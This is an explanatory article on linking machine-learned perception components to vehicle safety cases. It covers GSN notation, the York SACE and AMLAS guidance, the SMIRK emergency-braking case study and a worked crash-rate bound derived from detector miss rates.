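# Connecting machine-learning components to a system's safety case, and trading safety against efficiency

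## What a safety case is and where machine learning enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers write it, and regulators, customers or independent assessors judge whether it is convincing. Safety cases are central to the regulation of nuclear plants, railways, defence equipment and medical devices, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on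 strict pass/fail tests (session record, GlobalAutoRegs). One of the new regulations is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

A driverless car relies on machine-learned software for much of its perception, and safety cases have had a gap between claims about that software and claims about the whole vehicle. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies this gap in a set of safety-case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, a British defence laboratory. One sample claim in the templates is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. Another is that YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images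 that contain them. The templates don't link the two claims, so a reader cannot tell whether raising the detection rate to 95% would halve the crash rate or leave it unchanged.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their sample claims "rather speculative" and include them partly to show how poorly the usual measurements suit a safety case. The figure of 89 crashes per million miles is still odd. The evidence given with it is 110 disengagements (moments when a test driver takes over or the system gives up control) in 1.4 million miles, or about 79 per million. The 89 therefore looks like an upper confidence limit on disengagements, with each one counted as a crash. Yet simulations by Google/Waymo suggested that only about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. The templates also give inconsistent crash rates for ordinary American cars, about 2 per million miles in one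 place and 4.7 in another.

Even if both numbers were reliable, a missed traffic light would not necessarily cause a crash. The detector processes many images a second and may find a light in one image that it missed in the one before. In one set of tests that Bloomfield and colleagues review, errors were far more common when the light was far away, and the detector generally missed lights and seldom confused red with green. A car with a map of the lights can treat any light it fails to detect as red. Using such a map and GPS, the detector in those tests found 96% of the red lights within 100 metres.

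All of this suggests a crash rate far lower than one might fear from the 13% miss rate. But misses also cluster. On a benchmark for tracking pedestrians, one tracker failed to find about 24% of individual appearances and mostly lost 21.9% of the people. Bloomfield and colleagues take the closeness of those two figures as a sign that an object missed once may continue to be missed. The same 87% test result is therefore compatible with very different risks. If misses in successive images were independent, the chance of missing a light five times in a row would be 0.13 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 27,000. If a light missed once is missed every time, the chance is 13%, or about 1 in 8.

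### The basic terms

Salay and colleagues use a simpler example than traffic lights, a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. This section uses their example to define its terms.

A *hazard* is a behaviour or condition of the system that can lead to harm in some situation. Here it is an interruption in braking as the car approaches the stopped vehicle. The situation is part of the hazard, since the same interruption on an empty road harms nobody. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A *safety requirement* is something the system must do, or a failure rate it must not exceed, to keep a risk acceptable. An *allocated safety requirement* is a requirement, or a share of one, that engineers have assigned to a component. A risk is acceptable if its level is one that the responsible people have agreed to accept or that the law permits, though how that level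 should be set is disputed.

The *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Salay and colleagues assume summer daytime driving in clear weather in a small city, in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. A safety claim argued for that domain does not apply to driving on a snowy motorway.

The car detects other vehicles with a trained neural network, the *ML model*, which takes in laser-scanner measurements and outputs labelled boxes. The *ML component* includes the model and the code that prepares the measurements and cleans up the boxes. The car responds to the component's output, which can differ from the model's because the clean-up code can hide the model's mistakes or add new ones.

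A *missed detection* (false negative) is a failure to report something that is there, and a *false detection* (false positive) is a report of something that is not there. Either can be hazardous close to the car and may be harmless far away. A false detection, for example, can make a car brake hard in front of a following lorry. Salay and colleagues therefore sort errors by whether they can cause hazardous behaviour, and leave the benign ones out of the safety argument.

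### Drawing the argument

Until the 1990s, safety cases were almost entirely prose. Long prose arguments are hard to check, so researchers at York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw them as diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the current version. The braking example shows most of the notation.

A GSN diagram has a rectangle at the top containing a *goal*, which is a claim that is either true or false, such as "The car hits stopped vehicles ahead no more often than the permitted rate." A *context* box beside it specifies what the claim covers, here the operating domain and the permitted rate. A parallelogram below the goal contains the *strategy*, which describes how the author will break up the claim, such as "Argue over each cause of late braking." The strategy works only if the author has thought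 of every cause, so an oval marked "A" is attached to it, stating the *assumption* that the list is complete. Assumptions in GSN are deliberately left unsupported, so marking them shows reviewers where to challenge the argument.

The strategy has three smaller goals under it. The first is that the brakes stop the car within the expected distance. An arrow leads from this goal to a circle labelled "brake test report". The circle is a *solution*, the GSN term for a pointer to evidence. The second goal is that the driving software orders braking whenever the detector reports a stopped vehicle in the car's path, and its solution points to simulation results. The third is that missed detections cause late braking no more often than the detector's share of the permitted rate.

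The people who can argue for that last goal probably work on the detector, and they keep their argument in a separate *module*. The system's module shows their claim as an *away goal*, a rectangle with the name of the other module in its lower part. An away goal repeats a claim from another module, and the support for the claim must be in that module too. Anyone who cites an away goal also asserts that the contexts of the two modules match. If the detector team tested only on Californian streets and the car is to drive in Karlsruhe, the diagram contains an error, even if every box in it is true.

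An *assurance claim point*, drawn as a small black square on a link or an element, shows that a separate argument gives the reasons for confidence in that link or element. A square on the circle labelled "detector test results" might lead to an argument that the test scenes resemble those the car will meet. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) puts these squares at many points in its model arguments, for example on the list of hazards, because uncertainty is the hard part of assuring an autonomous system.

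In these terms, the gap that Salay and colleagues found is a missing module between the upper module, about the vehicle, and the lower one, about the detector's test scores. They propose filling it with a linking argument, which starts from measured performance and ends in a claim that the upper module can use.

GSN does not show this gap by itself. An arrow between two goals means only that the author claims the lower one is enough to establish the upper, and the working group says explicitly that using the notation does not make an argument true. An author could draw an arrow from "identifies traffic lights in 87% of images" to "at most 89 crashes per million miles" without breaking any of the notation's rules. The 2021 version lets reviewers object on the diagram itself, by drawing a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to whatever it challenges and a cross over anything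 defeated. The working group warns that it is easy to attack valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference from it. Here the fault is in the inference from the traffic-light test to the crash rate, and the test itself may be valid.

### Why the usual treatment of software does not carry over

Safety cases covered software long before machine learning, and engineers had settled ways of dealing with it. *Safety Case Patterns*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives a simplified example for a control system. One hazard must have a probability below one in a million per year, and another below one in a thousand. The software has no such numerical target. Instead, the claim is that developers built the main protection system to integrity level 4 and the backup to level 2, where an integrity level is a grade of rigour in development. The evidence is a record of the process they followed.

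The thinking behind this split runs roughly as follows. A brake valve wears out, and a failure rate describes it well. A conventional program does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and then it fails whenever the input that triggers the mistake arrives. Engineers therefore write down what the program should do, check it against that specification with a thoroughness that rises with the stakes, and give it no failure probability. (Reliability researchers do estimate failure rates for software from operating experience, and Bloomfield and colleagues draw on some of that work. Grading by integrity level does without it.)

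A learned model disrupts this arrangement at the start because nobody can write its specification. Salay and colleagues note that developers turn to machine learning for perception tasks because those tasks are hard to specify. The model also causes a problem at the end, because developers release it knowing that it makes errors. If a detector misses 13% of traffic lights, the cause is not a bug that a more careful team would have caught. A rigorous process still matters, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence about the data and the training process as well as about trials. But rigour cannot complete the safety argument, since even an impeccable process produces a model that is sometimes wrong.

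A machine-learning component can be given a failure rate, as the valve can, but the component's rate also depends on the inputs it meets, while the valve's depends largely on the valve itself. If *T*(*x*) is the correct answer to an input *x* and *C*(*x*) is the component's answer, the component errs on every input where *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*), and its error rate is the total probability of meeting such an input. That probability depends on where and when the component is used. A hypothetical detector that misses 2% of vehicles by day and 20% by night would miss 3.8% overall in a fleet that meets a tenth of its vehicles at night. The same detector would miss 11% in a fleet that meets half of its vehicles at night.

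Real detectors vary about as much. Bloomfield and colleagues report one traffic-light detector's average precision on three test sets. This score, from 0 to 1, summarises how well a detector finds the lights that are there without reporting ones that aren't. The detector scored 0.85 on German images, 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, although its training data included images from all three countries. They conclude that evidence of this sort should include where the training and test data came from. Their templates pair the 87% claim with a second claim, that the traffic lights in the data resemble those where the vehicle will operate. Without the second claim, we can infer very little about the vehicle from the 87%. Test results also support a reliability claim only for the version tested, so they don't carry over to a retrained detector.

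### Linking and trading

Guidance on safety cases does not yet settle how a claim about a component can support a claim about the system. Hawkins and colleagues carry safety requirements from the vehicle down to its subsystems and leave machine-learned components to a companion guide, AMLAS, while the Bloomfield templates surround the component with monitors that guard against its bad behaviour. Both approaches still require someone to convert errors per image into harm per mile, or to explain why that is unnecessary. Measuring the finished car's crash rate directly would avoid this step, but Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a test programme alone could gather enough miles in all the environments that matter.

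The other question is how much safety a developer may give up for speed, availability or lower cost, and on what grounds. Developers already face this tradeoff when they configure the detector. A detector typically attaches a confidence score to each object, and developers choose the minimum score at which the car reacts. Lowering it makes the car miss fewer stopped vehicles but brake unnecessarily more often. A limit on crashes cannot determine the setting by itself, because a car that never drives would satisfy any such limit. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the new UN rules call for automated driving at least as good as that of a competent human driver. This sets a minimum but does not specify how far above it a maker should go. Hawkins and colleagues accept that new risks have to be traded against the benefits of autonomy, but they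 assume that others have already agreed on what "sufficiently safe" means.

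## Passing safety requirements down level by level

Safety researchers at the University of York link a component to its system by working from the top down. Engineers first state what the whole system must do to be safe. They then divide that requirement among the subsystems, and each subsystem's share among its components, explaining in writing at every step why the lower requirements are enough to secure the higher one. On this view, a detection rate has no bearing on safety until someone has shown which system requirement it serves. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues require evidence that the model meets safety requirements that come from the system, so a good test score alone is not enough.

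One good reason for this view is that a test score usually counts all errors equally, although their consequences differ. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. Another reason is that requirements depend on the system around the model. A model that screens X-rays for cancer can be allowed to miss more cases if a clinician independently checks every image, so two hospitals could need different requirements for the same model.

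The York guidance has two parts. SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS covers any component that uses machine learning.

### From the system to its components

Hawkins and colleagues first issued SACE in 2022 and revised it in July 2026, mainly changing the verification stage. Engineers who follow SACE start with the operating context, which includes what the system does without human control, the conditions it will work in and the scenarios it will encounter. They have to consider the hazards when choosing how much detail to include. For an office robot, listing "walls" isn't enough, because a laser scanner may fail to detect a translucent wall.

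The engineers then look for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. For example, a car approaches a roundabout with a cyclist to its right and enters anyway. For each decision the system must make, the engineers compare the actual surroundings with how the system might represent them. A car that detects a cyclist who isn't there may stop without warning and cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins and colleagues leave the detection error out of the description of the hazard because it is only a possible cause.

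The next step is to write requirements that counter these scenarios. These requirements form the *safe operating concept*, which takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and may include tighter operating limits for use after a failure. They concern behaviour that an outsider could observe. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To calculate that distance, engineers must make assumptions about both vehicles' brakes and the road's friction, and the safety case has to state and check those assumptions.

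From here the engineers repeat the same process at every level of the design. A self-driving car, for example, might consist of sensing, control and actuation. Control includes perception, and perception includes a detector. For each requirement, the engineers present evidence that the design meets it, pass it down as more detailed requirements on the next level, or do both. They also look for dangers that the design has introduced. For instance, a passenger shuttle's cameras may work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so that the shuttle drives too close to the footpath. The remedy might be a design change, a new requirement or a limit on where the shuttle operates.

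Limits found at a lower level can also change the requirements. If a bought-in sensor cannot meet its original requirements, the engineers may add another component and divide the work differently, provided that every requirement still traces back to the safe operating concept. Hawkins and colleagues say that someone must also explain why the lower-level requirements are sufficient, because a record of which requirement came from which is not enough.

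When a requirement reaches a component that uses machine learning, SACE refers the engineers to AMLAS, which assumes that someone has already developed the component's requirements correctly. SACE is unclear about whether it covers that work. Its introduction excludes it and stops at the requirements for subsystems, but its repeating pattern extends to components.

### Inside the machine-learned component

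AMLAS has six stages. In the first, engineers establish which safety requirements apply to the component and word them without reference to machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. In the second stage, the engineers translate these requirements into terms they can measure on a model. "Correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The engineers must set requirements for performance and for robustness, which means still performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

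The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. In the fourth stage, developers train the model and record their choices. In the fifth, they verify it on data not used in training. In the sixth, they install it in the system and test whether the system still meets its safety requirements, including when the model makes mistakes.

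The top claim of the resulting safety case, G1.1, is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim assumes that the system safety process has identified those requirements correctly (assumption A1.1). AMLAS offers no support for A1.1, and Hawkins and colleagues say that the argument and evidence for it belong in the overall system's safety case. This division is sensible, but it means that a component's safety case can be complete and correct while the component is unsafe. If the engineers required detection at 50 metres when they should have required it at 80, no argument or evidence below G1.1 will reveal the mistake.

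Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the first two stages for a camera that looks for stop signs. They would start from the number of signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then allow for how many signs the car will pass and how many images it will take of each. They arrive at three requirements:

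- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- The probability of reporting a sign that does not exist is below 1% in each image.
- The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The steps are the right ones, but Paterson and colleagues give no figures for them, so a reader cannot see why the answer is 95% instead of 90% or 99%. Suppose that a careful driver passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and misses one. The car may then miss at most 0.2% of signs. To convert this limit into a rate per image, engineers need to know how the car combines successive images and whether a sign missed in one image is likely to be missed in the next. The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the car. At ten images a second, a detector could report nearly 360 nonexistent signs an hour and still comply, which is tolerable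 only if another part of the car filters out isolated reports.

The second stage replaces all three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and sign obstruction. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance. Hawkins and colleagues warn in AMLAS that relying on one measure is likely to produce systems that pass their tests and still behave in unintended ways. The stop-sign example seems open to the same problem, because a detector could miss too many signs and still reach 0.90 by making very few false reports.

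The proposed justification for 0.90 would also establish the wrong implication. Paterson and colleagues would show that a box which fits too badly to meet the score also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. A developer could establish this and still have a detector that scores 0.90 and puts signs two metres from where they are. The safety case needs the converse, that any detector which meets the score also meets the requirement.

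### SMIRK: a complete safety case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe they are the first people other than the creators of AMLAS to apply it completely. They applied it to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian and a monitor, called a safety cage, then finds that the image resembles the training data.

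The operating domain was very small: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

The system requirement is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop with all the partner organisations identified two ways of violating this requirement. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which would probably be the more severe error, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They note that ghost braking can be fatal and that the driver can do almost nothing about it. They also use the workshop to support assumption A1.1.

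They then wrote two requirements for the component, one for each hazard, and refined these into numerical limits. A team that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The table gives the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
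| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process ten images a second, and its slowest response in the system tests took about a twentieth of a second. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

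For the last row of the table, the requirement as first stated is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. That permits two or more misses in 1% of sequences. When they report the results, they use a limit of 3% without explaining the change. The combined system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the original 1%. This is probably the SMIRK measure most closely tied to safety, because a car can brake in time after one missed image but perhaps not after several. The York method is meant to catch requirements being loosened in this way, but here it happened between two sections of the same safety case.

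SMIRK needs the monitor because the detector alone makes twice as many false detections as the limit allows. With the monitor, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, and the system rejected every cube and pyramid in the test data. But missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. The car doesn't brake when the monitor rejects an image, so any pedestrian it wrongly rejects as an anomaly is missed. The monitor also keeps treating anything it has rejected once as an anomaly.

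Comparing the results with and without the monitor shows that all 2,762 extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car. In 2,546 of them, the pedestrian was a construction worker, the only man in the test data. The developers had trained the system on two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the monitor may well have classed him as unlike the training data. The combined system missed him in 3.8% of images and missed the woman in the test data in 0.13%. SMIRK's stated operating domain includes road workers, and one of its requirements is to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply, although Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group.

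The whole system then went through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pairing of factors such as distance, speed and angle. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 metres per second to 15.99. Hard braking would normally remove several metres per second in the second or so before they met, so this result is hard to reconcile with the report that SMIRK braked at once.

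Both collisions count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake. Nobody could reasonably expect a car to avoid every pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead, but SMIRK is meant to prevent or soften collisions, and a requirement to start braking captures only part of that purpose. The gap is in the system requirement, which AMLAS takes as given.

Borg and colleagues report other limits. They say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle and that they have not analysed how far the safety case would carry over to one. The simulated scenes contain only what somebody put in them, so they included very few objects that the detector could mistake for a person. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that the researchers switched it off within 10 metres, and the detector did noticeably worse when a pedestrian was partly out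 of view. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so Borg and colleagues removed most of the record of who contributed what.

The York researchers also applied AMLAS outside driving. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for an ML Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection and Alert System* (2022), by Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, presents a safety case for a model that detects wildfires from small satellites. The model runs on board because the satellites can send only limited data to the ground. The hazards include failing to detect a fire and reporting one in the wrong place. The case illustrates why a component needs requirements from its system. If another satellite will pass over the same forest in an hour, a missed fire may be detected only an hour late, but with a single satellite the delay could be much longer. An acceptable miss rate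 therefore depends on the number of satellites and their orbits, which can't be learned by testing the model.

### Whether the guidance shows how to do it

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification on AI in road vehicles, covers the same connection between system and component. Developers following it derive suitable safety requirements for the AI function and gather evidence for an argument about the safety of the whole vehicle, but it leaves much of the detail to them. Borg and colleagues say that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, similarly leaves each organisation to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

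Salay and colleagues, who proposed the linking argument, object that such guidance requires developers to refine their requirements but gives them no method for doing so. Shahbeigi and colleagues (2025) make the same objection. Hawkins and colleagues at York partly concede the point. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they can write down as a requirement, and they accept that even a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to produce for an open environment.

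SACE requires engineers to validate each level of requirements by checking that it preserves the intent of the level above, which means that the higher requirement would hold if developers implemented the lower ones correctly. A reviewer who applied this check to SMIRK would have asked why a limit of 1% had turned into 3%, and whether starting to brake is the same as protecting a pedestrian. The check is much less help to a developer who needs a number in the first place. Some engineers derive one from a permitted failure rate, as others have done for lane centring. Borg and colleagues took their 93% from AMLAS, where it is an example of a possible performance requirement and is not derived from an accident rate.

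Borg and colleagues say they validated the 93% figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in the system tests. But the detector in the system tests was far better than 93%, so those tests provide some evidence about a car with that detector and very little about whether 93% would be enough. The 96.1% in the table understates the detector's performance, because they divided by all the images within 80 metres, including about 5,900 that contained no pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one, or 98.0% with the monitor.

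A better way to find out, which Hawkins and colleagues suggest in AMLAS alongside expert review, is to simulate a system that meets the proposed requirements and observe what happens. For SMIRK, this would mean replacing the real detector with an artificial one that misses 7% of pedestrians and counting how often the car hits somebody. The artificial misses would have to cluster as a real detector's do, so the engineers would first need to measure that clustering.

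## Calculating a crash-rate bound from a detector's errors

Salay and colleagues want engineers to calculate how a component's errors affect the safety of its system. In their linking argument, only the lowest claims rest directly on test results. These claims concern single frames, where a frame is one laser scan or camera image together with the boxes that the detector draws on it. Every higher claim is a limit on a probability and follows by arithmetic from the claims below it. Anyone who accepts the test results and the stated assumptions must therefore accept the limit on the crash rate at the top.

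John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed this division of labour in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015). Evidence that crosses some threshold of credibility supplies the premises, and the rest is deductive logic. In most safety cases, the lower claims make the higher ones more plausible but don't guarantee them. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, whose templates contained the missing link, argued against this practice in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", because the author of a deductive step has to state whatever else it needs to be valid. GSN lets an author assume that a list of hazards is complete, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, they would add a claim to the effect of "something missing here" and leave it visibly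 unsupported.

### From crashes down to single frames

Salay and colleagues call their template the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP. Its top claim puts an upper limit on the probability that the car crashes in a randomly chosen frame because of the detector's errors, assuming every other part of the car works as designed. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), researchers have put the safety argument for pedestrian detection in a similar form, as a contract under which the component must reach a stated performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

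Engineers can't test the top claim directly, so they divide it among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern combines a driving situation in which a particular wrong move would cause a crash, given how other road users react, with the error sequences that would lead the car to make that move. For example, if a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches, the wrong move is to turn too soon, and the error sequences are those in which the detector misses or misplaces the oncoming car for long enough to cause that turn.

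The top-level limit is then a sum:

crash rate ≤ residual + pattern 1 + pattern 2 + …

The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues call the total a risk budget because engineers can increase one pattern's share only by reducing another's or raising the total. The patterns should not overlap, but if two do, engineers can treat the overlap as a separate pattern.

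Each pattern's share is a product of three probabilities:

pattern *i* = P(crash | situation and errors) × P(errors | situation) × P(situation)

The last factor, the *exposure*, is how often the car gets into the situation. It should already be in the vehicle's safety case, because the same hazard appears there. The middle factor, the *pattern rate*, depends on the detector. The first factor is the chance that the errors end in a crash. Engineers can estimate it by injecting errors into a simulator, or cautiously set it to 1. They must also show that misperception cannot cause a crash in this situation unless one of the listed error sequences occurs.

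Because error rates vary with conditions such as rain, glare or crowding, engineers split the pattern rate by condition and multiply the rate in each condition by the share of situations in which that condition holds:

pattern rate = Σ (rate in condition *j* × share of condition *j*)

In the last step, engineers choose, for each condition, a formula that converts the chance of an error in one frame into the chance of a dangerous sequence. They estimate the single-frame chance as the share of test frames from that situation and condition in which the detector's output falls inside the pattern, plus a margin for sampling error. The printed formula for this share counts the frames outside the pattern, evidently by mistake. Unlike mean average precision, the estimate leaves out harmless errors.

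### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full, using the braking example from the start of this account. The laser-scan detector is PointPillars, and the test data come from KITTI, a set of driving recordings made around Karlsruhe. The car travels at up to 11.11 metres per second (40 km/h) and processes ten frames a second. It brakes at 2.01 m/s² normally and at up to 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. A tracker between the detector and the driving software keeps each vehicle on record until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.

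At top speed, the car should start braking about 35 metres from the stopped vehicle. It then takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop four metres short. If the tracker loses the vehicle during this time, the car may stop braking or even accelerate. Salay and colleagues use physics and simulation to find that the shortest tracking interruption that can cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the vehicle, with the car accelerating at its maximum of 3.02 m/s².

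A rough hand calculation supports this figure. At 19.65 metres the car has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. After the interruption it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. Emergency braking from that speed takes 15.4 metres, so a slightly longer interruption would cause a collision.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. Salay and colleagues define the pattern as 14 or more misses among the 55 frames, in any order. This definition includes some harmless sequences, such as two separate runs of nine, but they cautiously assume that every sequence that fits the pattern ends in a crash.

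The paper tests the detector on frames with a car ahead and separates out crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. The detector was expected to have more misses in crowded scenes.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on miss rate (99% interval) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
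| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The fourth row comes from the binomial formula. If *p* is the limit on the miss rate, the chance of at least 14 misses is

Σ C(55, *l*) × *p*^*l* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), for *l* from 14 to 55,

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames out of 55. The formula assumes that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, which is open to dispute. The two shares add up to slightly more than 1 because both are upper limits.

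Adding the last row gives a pattern rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. The limit for the whole pattern is therefore

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

### Crashes per hour

Salay and colleagues give the figure only per frame. A car that processes ten frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so their figure works out to 0.0079 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours of driving, for this single pattern. At a steady 40 km/h, that is one crash about every 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles. By comparison, even the higher of the rates that Bloomfield's templates give for ordinary American cars is below 5 per million miles, counting crashes of all kinds.

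The figure is an upper limit inflated by several cautious assumptions, so it doesn't show that the car is dangerous. One assumption is that the car meets a stationary vehicle at every intersection while driving at the speed limit, which few cars do. The assumption that 14 scattered misses always cause a crash probably matters far more. The tracker drops a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so this kind of crash cannot happen without such a run. If misses were independent and occurred in 11% of frames, a run of nine would occur in about one approach in ten million, whereas the calculation counts a crash in one approach in 485. Simulating the chance of a crash could therefore lower the limit enormously, but the new limit would depend even more heavily on misses being independent.

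Salay and colleagues also don't say whether 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ would be good enough. They leave the target to the vehicle's safety case. The example shows that one can calculate a crash rate from a miss rate, but it is not evidence that this detector is safe.

### The 67 crowded frames

Crowded scenes supply 89% of the pattern rate, although they make up about 4% of scenes and the detector missed *fewer* cars in them. The cause is the size of the sample. A miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means three misses. Salay and colleagues calculate the margin for sampling error as

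2.58 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*),

where *m* is the measured miss rate and *N* the number of frames. This adds 1.5 percentage points for the ordinary scenes and 6.5 for the crowded ones.

The binomial formula magnifies the difference between the measured miss rate and its upper limit. At the measured rate of 4.5%, 14 misses would occur in about one approach in 9.5 million, compared with one in 485 at the limit of 11%. Most of the calculated risk in crowded scenes therefore comes from uncertainty about the miss rate. If the team tested the same detector on 1,479 crowded frames and again found a miss rate of 4.5%, the limit would fall to 5.9% and the calculated time between crashes would rise from 126 hours to about 1,100.

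Even so, 11% is too low a limit. The formula for the margin relies on a normal approximation, which Salay and colleagues consider adequate for samples of more than 30. But the approximation also needs a reasonable number of misses, and three is too few. A detector that really missed 11% of cars would still miss three or fewer in 67 frames about 5% of the time. At the confidence level they chose, that should happen only 0.5% of the time. (With none missed, their formula would have given a margin of zero and a miss rate of at most 0%, as if 67 frames could prove the detector perfect.)

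An exact binomial limit avoids the problem. It is the miss rate at which the chance of seeing three or fewer misses falls to 0.5%, which here is 15.4%. This raises the chance of at least 14 misses in a crowded approach from 0.2% to 3.7%. For ordinary scenes, the limit rises only from 6.7% to 6.9%. With both exact limits, the pattern rate is 1.6 × 10⁻³ and the crash-rate bound is 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. That is one crash every eight hours instead of one every 126, so a routine choice of statistical formula changes the bound by a factor of 16.

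Another, smaller problem is that Salay and colleagues use the share of crowded scenes in the whole test set, which is 3.5% before the margin, but the calculation needs their share among approaches to a stopped car. Among the frames with a car ahead, 67 of 1,546 (4.3%) were crowded. Using that share, with its own margin, would increase the crowded scenes' contribution by about a third.

A developer could have obtained a much better result by not separating the crowded scenes. All 1,546 frames together contain 80 misses, so the same approximate formula would give a miss-rate limit of 6.6% and a calculated time between crashes of about 1,200 hours. Separating the scenes was still the right decision, because the chance of 14 misses rises so steeply with the miss rate that a few difficult scenes could cause most of the crashes, and an average over all scenes would hide this. But a team that splits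 its data without collecting more will usually get a worse result, so a reviewer should ask which conditions the team chose not to separate.

### Confidence in the total

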